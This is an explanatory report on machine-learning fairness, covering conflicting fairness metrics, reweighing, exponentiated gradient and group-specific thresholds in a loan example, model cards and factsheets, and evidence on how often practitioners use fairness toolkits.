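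The choice of metric depends largely on how far a team trusts its data. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* page suggests demographic parity when the data are known to contain biases, because the recorded outcomes may not reflect what people deserved. If the outcomes are reliable, equal opportunity suits cases where missing a qualified person does much more harm than approving an unqualified one, and equalized odds suits cases where the two mistakes matter about equally. Demographic parity does not prevent the uneven accuracy described earlier, which can do lasting damage. For example, if the bank chose borrowers carefully in group A and at random in group B, more of group B's borrowers would default, and the whole group would acquire a bad credit record.

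The example assumes that somebody knows which applicants were qualified. A real bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, so it cannot tell how many of the 28 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid. It can calculate selection rates exactly, but it has to estimate true-positive rates.

Small groups make the measured gap less certain. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, and by a standard approximation the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.4 runs from about 0.16 to 0.64. The bank can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but not that it is large. If the bank tests enough small groups, a few will fail by chance. Fairlearn's maintainers recommend statistical corrections for this.

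They still advise looking within whole groups, citing graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. Women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. A bank could find the same pattern if one group applied more often for large, unsecured loans.

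### Why the metrics conflict

Let q be the share of a group that is qualified. The group's selection rate is then its true-positive rate × q plus its false-positive rate × (1 − q). If a model satisfies equalized odds, both groups have the same true-positive rate T and the same false-positive rate F, and subtracting one selection rate from the other gives:

selection rate of A − selection rate of B = (T − F) × (q of A − q of B)

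When the groups have different shares of qualified people, the right-hand side is zero only if T equals F. Such a model approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it can't help choose between them. Any useful model must therefore violate demographic parity or equalized odds.

The bank in the example avoids this problem because half of each group is qualified. Suppose only 10 of the 40 applicants in group B were qualified. A model that approved 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups would satisfy equalized odds, but it would approve 30 of 60 people in group A (50%) and 12 of 40 in group B (30%). To bring group B up to 50%, the bank would have to approve 20 of its members, at least ten of them unqualified, and group B's false-positive rate would rise to at least one in three. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail demographic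 parity, because it would approve 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

The news organisation ProPublica and the software company Northpointe argued publicly over whether a tool for predicting reoffending was biased, and IBM's researchers saw the dispute as fundamentally about which metric was right. Fairlearn's maintainers say that no mathematical approach can settle such conflicts between metrics, because they come from different understandings of fairness. That seems right, since someone who thinks group B has fewer qualified applicants because of past discrimination has a reason to want equal selection rates, while someone who thinks the bank should answer only for its own mistakes has a reason to want equalized odds.

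### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing changes how much each past record counts in a model's training. Kamiran and Calders designed it to remove discrimination from data without altering anyone's recorded outcome. It is one of the nine methods in the first release of AI Fairness 360.

To see how it works, treat the 100 decisions in the example as a bank's past decisions, which a new model will learn to imitate. The label is now whether the bank approved someone, and nobody knows who was qualified. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of records it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has:

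weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

Group A makes up 0.6 of the records and group B 0.4. The bank approved 48 people in all, so the shares of approvals and rejections are 0.48 and 0.52.

| Group and past decision | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| A, rejected | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 ÷ 0.24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
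| B, approved | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 ÷ 0.12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| B, rejected | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 ÷ 0.28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains that a combination gets a weight above 1 if it is rarer than expected and below 1 if it is more common. Approved members of group B are the rarest compared with what independence would predict, so each counts as 1.6 people. The weighted approval rate is 28.8 ÷ 60 = 0.48 for group A and 19.2 ÷ 40 = 0.48 for group B. *ABCinML* (2022) notes that the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. If an algorithm doesn't, a team can draw a new training set in which records with higher weights appear more often.

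Equal rates in the data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), the method assumes that if group and label are unrelated in the training data, and the model's predictions are close to the labels, the predictions should also be unrelated to group. But real models only approximate their labels, and a feature such as a postal code can still carry information about the group.

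IBM's researchers tested reweighing on census records, where the favourable outcome was a high income, and the difference between women and men in held-out data shrank from −0.2021 to −0.0119. But they measured this on the weighted records, where the weights produce the improvement almost by definition. Models they trained on such data became noticeably fairer and lost little accuracy. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) compared reweighing with their own method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* and found that reweighing often left substantial differences. So reweighing usually helps, but a team has to measure the trained model to know by how much.

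Reweighing also gives the same weight to every record with the same group and label. If two of the twelve approvals in group B were mistakes, as in the original example, those two records get a weight of 1.6, the same as the ten correct ones. The method makes most sense when a team distrusts the past decisions and has no better record of who deserved approval.

### During training: exponentiated gradient

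Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method, which Agarwal and colleagues developed, retrains a model many times and adjusts the cost of its mistakes after each round. It works with any standard learning algorithm that accepts weights. Suppose the bank does have reliable data on who repaid, and wants a model that predicts repayment with roughly equal selection rates. The procedure runs as follows:

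1. Train a model in the ordinary way, with every mistake costing 1.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate. In the example the overall rate is 0.48, so group A is 0.12 above it and group B is 0.18 below.
3. Add a charge for approving members of group A and a discount for approving members of group B. The two have to balance across all applicants. Since group A has 60% of them and group B 40%, a charge of 0.2 goes with a discount of 0.3.
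4. Retrain the model with the new costs. Rejecting a qualified member of group A now costs 0.8 and approving an unqualified one costs 1.2. For group B the costs are 1.3 and 0.7.
5. Measure again, raise the charges where a group is still too far from the overall rate, and repeat until further rounds would change very little.

The costs in step 4 closely resemble the weights from reweighing. Reweighing sets its weights once, from the data alone, while exponentiated gradient keeps adjusting its costs in response to the model's predictions, so it can get closer to a chosen limit. The same procedure works for equalized odds, with separate penalties for qualified and unqualified people.

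The result is a collection of models, each with a probability. For each new applicant, the software picks one model at random according to these probabilities and uses its decision. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, if each round of retraining finds the best available model, this mixture comes as close as the user wants to the lowest error on the training data that the fairness limit allows. For new applicants, the limit holds only approximately, and less closely for small groups. With most kinds of model, halving this deviation from the limit takes about four times as much data from the group.

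Random decisions are awkward for a bank because the same person could apply twice with identical details and get different answers, which a loan officer would struggle to explain. Agarwal and colleagues also offered a grid search, which tries a range of penalties and keeps a single model, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy or a slightly larger gap. This is practical for two groups but quickly requires too much computation for more. With four groups, a search for equalized odds has to cover six dimensions.

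Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, the bar exam and occupations. It matched or beat reweighing, group-specific thresholds and a relabelling method, and on most of the datasets nearly all the methods cut the differences between groups sharply without much loss of accuracy. The method's five inventors, four of them at Microsoft, ran this comparison themselves, and benchmark datasets are much tidier than a bank's records. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that improving fairness by these metrics often reduces accuracy less than one might fear.

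The original method handles only yes-or-no decisions and usually one definition of fairness at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes.

### After training: group-specific thresholds

Many models produce a score, and the organisation approves everyone who scores above a threshold. If the bank lowered the threshold for group B, it would approve more of that group without retraining the model. This is useful when a team has bought a model and cannot change how it works.

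Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer automatically picks, from all possible thresholds for each group, the combination that best serves a goal such as accuracy while meeting the chosen fairness criterion. In Fairlearn's own example, the model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and the criterion is an equal true-positive rate for women and men. One fixed threshold per sex rarely makes the rates exactly equal, so the tool chooses at random between two thresholds for each. A man with a score of 0.105 is always predicted to return, and a man with a score of 0.097 never is. A woman with either score is predicted to return about 37% of the time.

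In a second example, which compares patients by race, the model distinguished best among Asian patients. To satisfy equalized odds, the tool brings their error rates into line with everyone else's by ignoring an Asian patient's score about 45% of the time and tossing a slightly biased coin instead. Philosophers call this "levelling down" because it makes the better-served group worse off and helps nobody. A bank could do the same by approving only 15 of the 30 qualified people in group A, which would close the gap in true-positive rates without changing the outcomes for group B.

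Setting separate thresholds for different groups creates a legal problem, because two people with identical scores can get different decisions based on their group. Fairlearn's maintainers warn that, where anti-discrimination laws apply, one might argue this is "disparate treatment" under American law or direct discrimination under European law. An engineer who sets separate lending thresholds for men and women in order to be fair could therefore expose the bank to a claim of sex discrimination.

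Reweighing and exponentiated gradient use group membership during training, but the finished model does not need it. If the bank leaves the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs, the model applies the same rule to everyone. That probably weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the bank still took sex or race into account when it built the rule. A team considering any of these methods for loans or jobs should talk to a lawyer first.

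### What the toolkits leave to the user

A toolkit compares only the groups a team specifies, so if the team doesn't think of a group, such as immigrants, the toolkit won't compare it. The What-If Tool and Fairness Indicators make it easy to combine attributes, such as sex and race, but the user still has to decide which combinations to check.

The user also has to choose among 71 metrics, which is hard to do well. In early versions of IBM's web demonstration, visitors selected a dataset, one or two sensitive attributes and one of up to five metrics. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, so IBM's researchers let visitors choose only the dataset and showed all five metrics at once. Users who apply the toolkit to their own data, such as banks, still have to choose a metric.

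Fairness metrics also have no threshold that applies everywhere. Many people borrow one from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, which treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The bank's ratio of 0.5 clearly fails that test, but Fairlearn's maintainers say the rule has no validity outside federal employment law. Even there, a ratio below 0.8 is only initial evidence of discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 does not make a hiring system fair or lawful.

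Exponentiated gradient requires the user to enter a limit on how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate. This is easy to mistake for a limit on the gap between groups, which can be up to twice as large when two groups are on opposite sides of the overall rate, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out for the closely related grid search. A team that wants a gap of at most five percentage points should enter 0.025 to be safe. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page states that its algorithms come with mathematical guarantees about a metric but that this "does not mean that the results are fair", and Weerts and colleagues add that the right decision is sometimes not to release the system.

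Finally, the team has to obtain the sensitive data, and the law may restrict what a lender can ask. Measurement, reweighing and exponentiated gradient require the group of each person in the test or training data, but group-specific thresholds also require the group of every new applicant when the lender decides. A bank that learned the ethnicity of 5,000 past customers from a voluntary survey could use the first three methods, but it could not apply separate thresholds to a new applicant who declined to state their ethnicity.

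## What do factsheets and model cards record, and do teams fill them in?

IBM's factsheets, Google's model cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes are formats for recording the results of fairness tests so that people outside the team can use them. All three have room for results by group. On the largest public site for sharing models, however, most developers leave fairness out of their documentation or mention it only briefly. Researchers know much less about the documents that teams write for internal use.

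### IBM's factsheets

Arnold and colleagues first posted their proposal in August 2018. They placed fairness under safety, with two main questions for suppliers:

- Did the supplier check each dataset for bias, and what did it do to make the data fair and representative?
- Does the service itself detect and correct bias?

For both, the supplier describes what it checked, how, and what it found, such as different error rates for different groups. If it reduced a bias, it gives the size of the bias before and after, names the technique, and reports how the other performance metrics changed, because reducing the bias may have lowered accuracy.

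Other parts of the form also cover fairness. Suppliers state whether they know of examples of bias, whether people harmed by the service have any means of redress, and whether regular tests after release cover fairness. Arnold and colleagues also wanted suppliers to report each performance metric separately for relevant categories of people, such as age groups.

Under the factsheet proposal, suppliers could skip questions that did not apply and answer "Proprietary" to protect trade secrets. They could add new test results to a factsheet but never remove old ones, and they had to issue a new version after any change to the service.

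A sample factsheet in the proposal shows how easy it is to fill in the form badly. The supplier of a fictitious fingerprint-checking service admits that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labour. Under fairness, though, the supplier reports testing the service on its own employees and other office workers in its building and seeing no systematic differences. Few office workers do manual labour, so they are the wrong people to test. The researchers expected real suppliers to answer in much more detail, but the form had no minimum standard for an answer.

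Arnold and colleagues thought customer demand and peer pressure could make factsheets required in practice, like Energy Star labels on appliances. They expected outside certification to replace suppliers' own tests only for the most consequential uses. They compared these uses to children's toys, which a supplier cannot declare safe on its own.

IBM later built factsheets into watsonx.governance, a commercial product it released in 2023. The software automatically collects details of a model as it moves from proposal through testing to use, and staff add the rest. Arnold and colleagues had hoped for this kind of automation because filling in the form by hand is laborious. The 2018 factsheet was a supplier's statement to outside customers, but the commercial version is mostly an internal record for the organisation that runs the model.

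### Google's model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Their template has nine sections:

| Section | What the developers record |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version and type, and any fairness constraints used in training |
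| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect performance, and which of these the developers tested |
| Metrics | The measures chosen and why, decision thresholds, and uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developers prepared them |
| Training data | The same where possible, or at least how groups are distributed in the data |
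| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data, and further tests to run |

The most demanding part of a model card is the "Factors" section, where developers list the groups for which performance might foreseeably vary and the groups they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. For example, a team that expects performance to vary with age but hasn't tested its model on older people has to explain why.

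Mitchell and colleagues cited a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 to show why results for combinations of groups matter. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

The researchers filled in two cards themselves. One covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, with error rates by sex and age. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also records that the dataset had no labels for race or skin type, so nobody could check error rates by either. The other card compares two versions of Perspective API's toxic-comment detector. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated such terms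 more evenly. Users had already noticed the problem by then. The researchers suggested that routine model cards might help teams catch such failures earlier, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also acknowledges the format's main weakness, which is that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. The paper says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, and it recommends outside audits as well.

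Google still publishes model cards, including for its Gemini models. Other organizations now use the name for almost any description attached to a model, from a few lines to a long report.

### Microsoft's Transparency Notes and newer cards

Microsoft writes Transparency Notes for customers who build on its AI services. They explain what a service can do, where it is likely to perform badly, and what to consider before deploying it. The fairness goals in the company's 2022 Standard required a team offering a platform service to outside customers to use the note for the fairness disclosures described earlier. A Transparency Note could therefore contain much the same results as a model card.

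In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft announced updated templates for model cards and training-data summaries, and new templates for "application cards" and "platform cards". It had published 20 application and platform cards since January. These cover a product's behaviour, capabilities, limitations, safety components and governance, and what customers should do to deploy it responsibly. Their purpose is close to that of a Transparency Note.

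The report does not describe what the new templates require on fairness. Its case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, gives some reason to doubt that they require much. The development teams' key risks were explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They did not include stereotyping, which is an obvious risk for software that draws people and had its own fairness goal in the 2022 Standard.

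### A weak and a good entry for a loan model

Suppose the bank from the earlier example tests its loan model on 100 past borrowers. Among those who repaid, the model approves 90% in group A and 50% in group B, as before. The bank then reweighs the training data and trains a second model, which approves 26 of the 30 in group A who repaid and 15 of the 20 in group B. These are two possible entries for the second model:

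| Item | Weak entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | "A diverse range of applicants." | "Groups A and B. We have not tested by age or sex." |
| Test data | "Historical data." | "100 past borrowers: 60 from A, 40 from B. Results may differ for people the bank used to reject, because we don't know whether they would have repaid." |
| Result | "We observed no systematic bias." | "Among people who repaid, the model approves 87% in A and 75% in B, a gap of 12 points (95% interval: −11 to 34)." |
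| Mitigation | "We followed best practice." | "We reweighed the training data. The gap was 40 points before. Overall accuracy fell from 76% to 75%." |
| Limits | "Users should exercise judgement." | "The test is too small to show whether a gap remains. Repeat it with more borrowers from B before relying on this model." |

The weak entry may be sincere, but nobody could check it because it names no group, number or dataset. The good entry discloses a gap and a test that was too small, which makes the model look worse, so a sales team might well prefer the weak one. A study that only checks whether a card has a fairness section would count both as complete.

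### How often public cards cover fairness

Most of the evidence on completion comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models and attach a card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

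| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

This analysis had no separate section for fairness, and developers mostly discussed bias under limitations. Only about 7% of all models, including those without cards, had a limitations section, and these sections often covered other matters, such as the maximum length of text a model can process. In the evaluation sections, developers tended to report one result for the whole test set instead of results by group, although comparing groups was Mitchell and colleagues' central idea for the model card.

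These figures are four years old, and the site has grown a lot since. Newer studies give very different numbers, largely because they count different things. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models found that 18% reported information about bias. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 60% of cards addressed bias and fairness, but the sample was only 100 cards. Over 90% of those cards described the model's architecture and computing needs, so they were probably more thorough than most on the site. Many of the fairness entries were also superficial, so the 60% probably includes a good number like the bank's weak one.

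*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model contains and where it came from. About 17% of the models had an entry for technical limitations and 10% had one for safety risks. The recorded figure was zero for both ethical considerations and intended use. Many model cards do describe intended use, so the extraction software probably missed both fields, and the zero for ethics is not good evidence that developers ignore the subject.

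*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares ethics guidelines with ten model cards, five that earlier studies had singled out as good and five for models then trending on Hugging Face. The developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook fairness, even though this selection should have favoured good documentation. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common this is.

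None of this shows how the big companies' own teams behave. Anyone, including students and hobbyists, can upload to Hugging Face, and an empty card on an abandoned class project does no harm. The cards for the 100 most downloaded models better represent the documentation people rely on, and in 2022 most of them had no limitations section.

Some researchers blame the format. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require results by group, the settings used for each test and the rate at which a model refuses requests. Its comparison of formats describes factsheets as covering fairness only at a high level. That seems to understate the 2018 proposal, under which suppliers would report error rates by group and the size of any bias before and after mitigation. IBM's questions were specific enough, but suppliers could answer them vaguely or skip them.

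### Why documents stay incomplete

Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why teams leave model cards incomplete. A Hugging Face employee on Liang and colleagues' team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Downloads of these models rose moderately over the next three weeks compared with 92 similar models, so developers who want people to use their models have some reason to write a card. Forty minutes is enough time to describe a model, but not to collect data on sensitive attributes and run a fairness test.

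Automation helps with some sections. In Liang and colleagues' data, about 85% of the environmental-impact sections came from model-building software that wrote part of the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to draft the card. Software can easily copy an energy estimate or a list of training settings into a card. It can copy fairness test results only after someone has chosen which groups to compare and run the test.

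IBM's researchers learned that no single form suited everyone. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) reported on making factsheets for nearly two dozen models. Their method starts with interviews about what a factsheet's readers need to know and what its writers can supply. Someone then drafts a template, the writers fill it in, and the readers judge whether it helps them. This should produce more useful documents than a long standard questionnaire. But the template could omit fairness if none of the readers brings it up, and a bank's loan applicants are unlikely to be interviewed. Since the researchers were developing their own company's format, their account shows that teams can produce factsheets with expert help, but not how many do so without it.

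*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) examines documentation of datasets rather than models. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet, a standard form for describing a dataset. The practitioners' usual documentation was ad hoc and served immediate needs. They wanted forms that worked with their existing tools and were filled in automatically where possible, and they had trouble judging what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

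More worryingly, they did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although it was a large part of the reason for the form. An engineer who sees a question about where the data came from as record-keeping may answer it accurately without noticing that a group is missing from the data. A study of fourteen people at one company cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that a completed form is weak evidence that anyone thought about fairness.

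### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to compare companies' disclosures. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Gemini, that developers adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

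The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the test, so the fall does not directly measure a change in how much companies disclosed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were stricter. The set of companies also changed, with four scored for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

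Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The overall figure doesn't separate this drop in disclosure from the effect of the new indicators.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while Google lost six points and Microsoft declined to take part. IBM's score shows that a company can publish very detailed information about a major model. It does not show that IBM's product teams routinely complete factsheets, because the score covered one flagship model, Granite 3.3, and IBM prepared its report specifically for the Index.

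The Index is also a poor measure of fairness reporting. Its 100 indicators cover training data, computing power, risks, usage and company policies, but none mentions fairness or bias. Earlier editions included the evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, but the 2025 edition merged this into general indicators on risk. A company could earn those points by publishing tests on dangerous chemistry, without comparing results across groups of people. The Index covers only public disclosures, so it doesn't measure what companies record internally or whether a model treats people fairly.

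It does show that companies publish capability results much more readily than risk results. Twelve of the 13 disclosed capability evaluations, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. IBM was among the four and Google was not. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to a bank or software supplier that finds a gap between groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time, so even a complete set of today's documents would be hard to compare from year to year.

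### Paperwork and performance targets

Critics object that teams fill in the documentation because they must, then build the same product as before. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt documentation, toolkits and guidelines, but they warn against treating these as isolated "compliance artifacts". They want regulators to put real accountability ahead of correct procedure.

Companies do write documentation when they have rules to comply with. Microsoft updated its templates partly to meet a California law on training data and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it published summaries for the affected models before the California law took effect. Voluntary documentation on Hugging Face is completed much less reliably. For a customer, a card completed only for compliance is still better than no card, provided the form requires facts that someone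 can check.

Managers can create a similar pressure by including documentation in a team's performance targets. Engineers then have a reason to finish the work even when a release date is close, and they can justify the hours to their own boss. But managers can count finished cards far more easily than they can judge their quality. Under a target of one card per release, the bank's weak entry would count as much as its good one and take a fraction of the time. A better target would require a reviewer from outside the team to repeat the fairness test from the information in the card. The weak entry would fail because the reviewer would not know which groups to compare.

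## How many practitioners use the fairness toolkits?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of practitioners who use fairness toolkits, and the two most substantial recent studies seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and concluded that practitioners have been actively adopting toolkits since 2023. But *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) searched public code and found only 20 applied projects that used one. The two findings describe different groups of people, and both are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

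### Awareness before and after 2022

In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first systematic study of practitioners' needs around fairness. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. They found large mismatches between the tools researchers offered and the help product teams wanted.

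Later researchers often use this study as a baseline, but it is a poor one for toolkit use. Holstein and colleagues could hardly have measured the uptake of IBM's AI Fairness 360 or Microsoft's Fairlearn. They first posted the study in December 2018, three months after IBM released its toolkit and more than a year before Microsoft described Fairlearn in its white paper.

In 2021, Lee and Singh used interviews, focus groups and surveys to identify gaps between what open-source fairness toolkits could do and what practitioners expected of them, according to Cannavale and colleagues. Deng and colleagues cite this work among five studies showing that practitioners had little familiarity with fairness and interpretability toolkits before 2022. These studies are thin evidence about a whole industry, because Lee and Singh wrote two of them and co-wrote a third, and another was about telepsychiatry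 platforms in urban India. The conclusion is still plausible because the toolkits were new, but the review gives no percentage to compare with later figures.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a 2024 survey by Marie Oldfield, which Deng and colleagues describe. Oldfield compared its results with those of Holstein and colleagues and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness an important concern in their modelling work. Oldfield took this as a sign that practitioners in general were giving fairness more priority, but acknowledged that the two surveys differed in design and sample. The difference in sample alone could explain the larger share, without any change in practitioners' views.

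Other surveys do not show a steady rise. In two studies from 2022 and 2023, practitioners ranked fairness among their higher priorities, but in two from 2024 and 2025 they ranked it below concerns such as reliability and safety. Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in context and sampling. They are probably right, but such differences could also explain Oldfield's result.

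A study by Emmanuelle Vaast avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. However, neither Oldfield's comparison nor Vaast's interviews show that more people use toolkits, because a data scientist who cares about fairness can check for it without one, for example by comparing approval rates in a spreadsheet.

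### The evidence for rising adoption

Deng and colleagues assembled their 161 studies by starting with 45 papers they already knew, searching databases, and then following citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed studies of people working on AI in industry, up to August 2025. The number of papers grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024, and two-thirds date from 2023 or later. As researchers interview more practitioners, they will meet more toolkit users, even if the share of practitioners who use toolkits stays the same.

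According to the review, practitioners since 2023 have been "actively adopting and adapting these toolkits". It cites five studies for this claim. Its examples of toolkits include Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool.

The most informative of the five is also the oldest. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine companies about involving users in the search for harmful behaviour in AI products. Eight of the 12 had used an open-source fairness toolkit. (A table in the paper marks nine as toolkit users, perhaps because it includes in-house tools.)

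Two-thirds is a high share, but these 12 practitioners were unusual. The researchers recruited people who had already involved users in finding fairness problems, or who were interested in doing so and had used crowdsourcing in their AI work. Fairness was part of the official job of nine of the 12, and eight worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of all practitioners, the 95% confidence interval for the share of toolkit users would run from about 39% to 86%.

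The study also doesn't easily support a claim about change since 2023, because the researchers first posted it in October 2022. The participants were interested in involving users partly because toolkits had disappointed them. One machine-learning engineer had first used toolkits to measure bias in language software, but found that harms such as stereotyping were hard to quantify without understanding why people felt offended. The engineer's team then held focus groups with users. The study is good evidence that some practitioners had tried toolkits at work, but weaker evidence that they used them routinely.

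Two of the other studies also interviewed specialists. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts on machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries who were involved in auditing AI systems for ethical problems. These are sensible people to ask about how fairness testing works, but an estimate based on their answers would overstate how many practitioners have the tools.

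The fourth study, *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025), reports on fieldwork with three start-ups. Ruster and Davis mainly aimed to question the idea that responsible AI has a "gap" between principles and practice that toolkits and guidelines can bridge. They call the existing collection of these materials "expansive and robust" but say the problem persists. Because the study covers only three start-ups, all already working on their principles, it cannot establish a trend across the industry.

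The last of the five, *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective* by Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, is a survey, and surveys are in principle better than interviews for counting users. But it covers fairness practices in general, such as balancing data or testing a model. Developers can do both with a few lines of ordinary code, so those who report balancing data have not necessarily used a toolkit.

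A separate survey, *From Expectation to Habit* by Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), asked software practitioners specifically about toolkits. It found that the main drivers of adoption were habit and the expectation that a toolkit would help people do their jobs. The importance of habit suggests that some respondents used toolkits regularly. But the study was designed to explain why some people adopt toolkits and others don't, not to estimate how many do.

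More than half of the people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, and three, including the lead author, also wrote the 2022 study of 12 practitioners. Still, there is little sign that the review was meant to promote the toolkits, since it reports that more than 120 of the papers found practitioners lacking the expertise or training for responsible-AI work. The bigger problem is that the five studies it cites cannot support a general claim about adoption.

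The review also has gaps in its coverage. Only nine of its 161 papers included participants from Asia, and most of the 161 dealt with conventional predictive models rather than generative AI. The search ended in August 2025, so the review does not cover any later changes in adoption.

### Toolkits in public code

People can misremember what they use or exaggerate it to an interviewer. Cannavale and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at code. They listed the functions of seven fairness toolkits, including AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Google's TensorFlow Model Remediation, and labelled each function by whether it measures or reduces unfairness. In March 2025, they searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for Python programs that imported any of these toolkits.

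The search found 1,096 repositories, which are folders that each hold the code for a project. The researchers then classified every repository by hand:

| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code for reproducing a research paper | 275 | 25.1% |
| Other academic or teaching material | 258 | 23.6% |
| Impossible to classify | 197 | 18.0% |
| Fairness tools | 115 | 10.5% |
| Other | 95 | 8.7% |
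| General machine-learning tools | 84 | 7.7% |
| Applied machine-learning projects | 31 | 2.8% |
| Small practice projects | 25 | 2.3% |
| Copies of a fairness toolkit | 15 | 1.4% |

Nearly half the repositories were for research or teaching, and only 31 seemed to be applied projects. Cannavale and colleagues then removed copies, duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code, which left 20. (The removals they list add up to ten, which would leave 21.)

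GitHub counted nearly 150,000 public AI projects in 2024. Even if all 1,096 repositories were among them, fairness toolkits would appear in less than 1% of those projects. The comparison is very rough because the two counts use different definitions. Many AI projects also have no reason to compare groups of people.

In the latest version of the 20 projects' code, the researchers found 106 calls to a toolkit. A call is a place where a program runs one of the toolkit's functions. Adding up their figures by toolkit gives the following:

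| Toolkit | Calls that measure unfairness | Calls that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 34 | 6 |
| Aequitas (University of Chicago) | 11 | 0 |
| Themis-ML | 4 | 0 |
| TensorFlow Model Remediation | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **99** | **7** |

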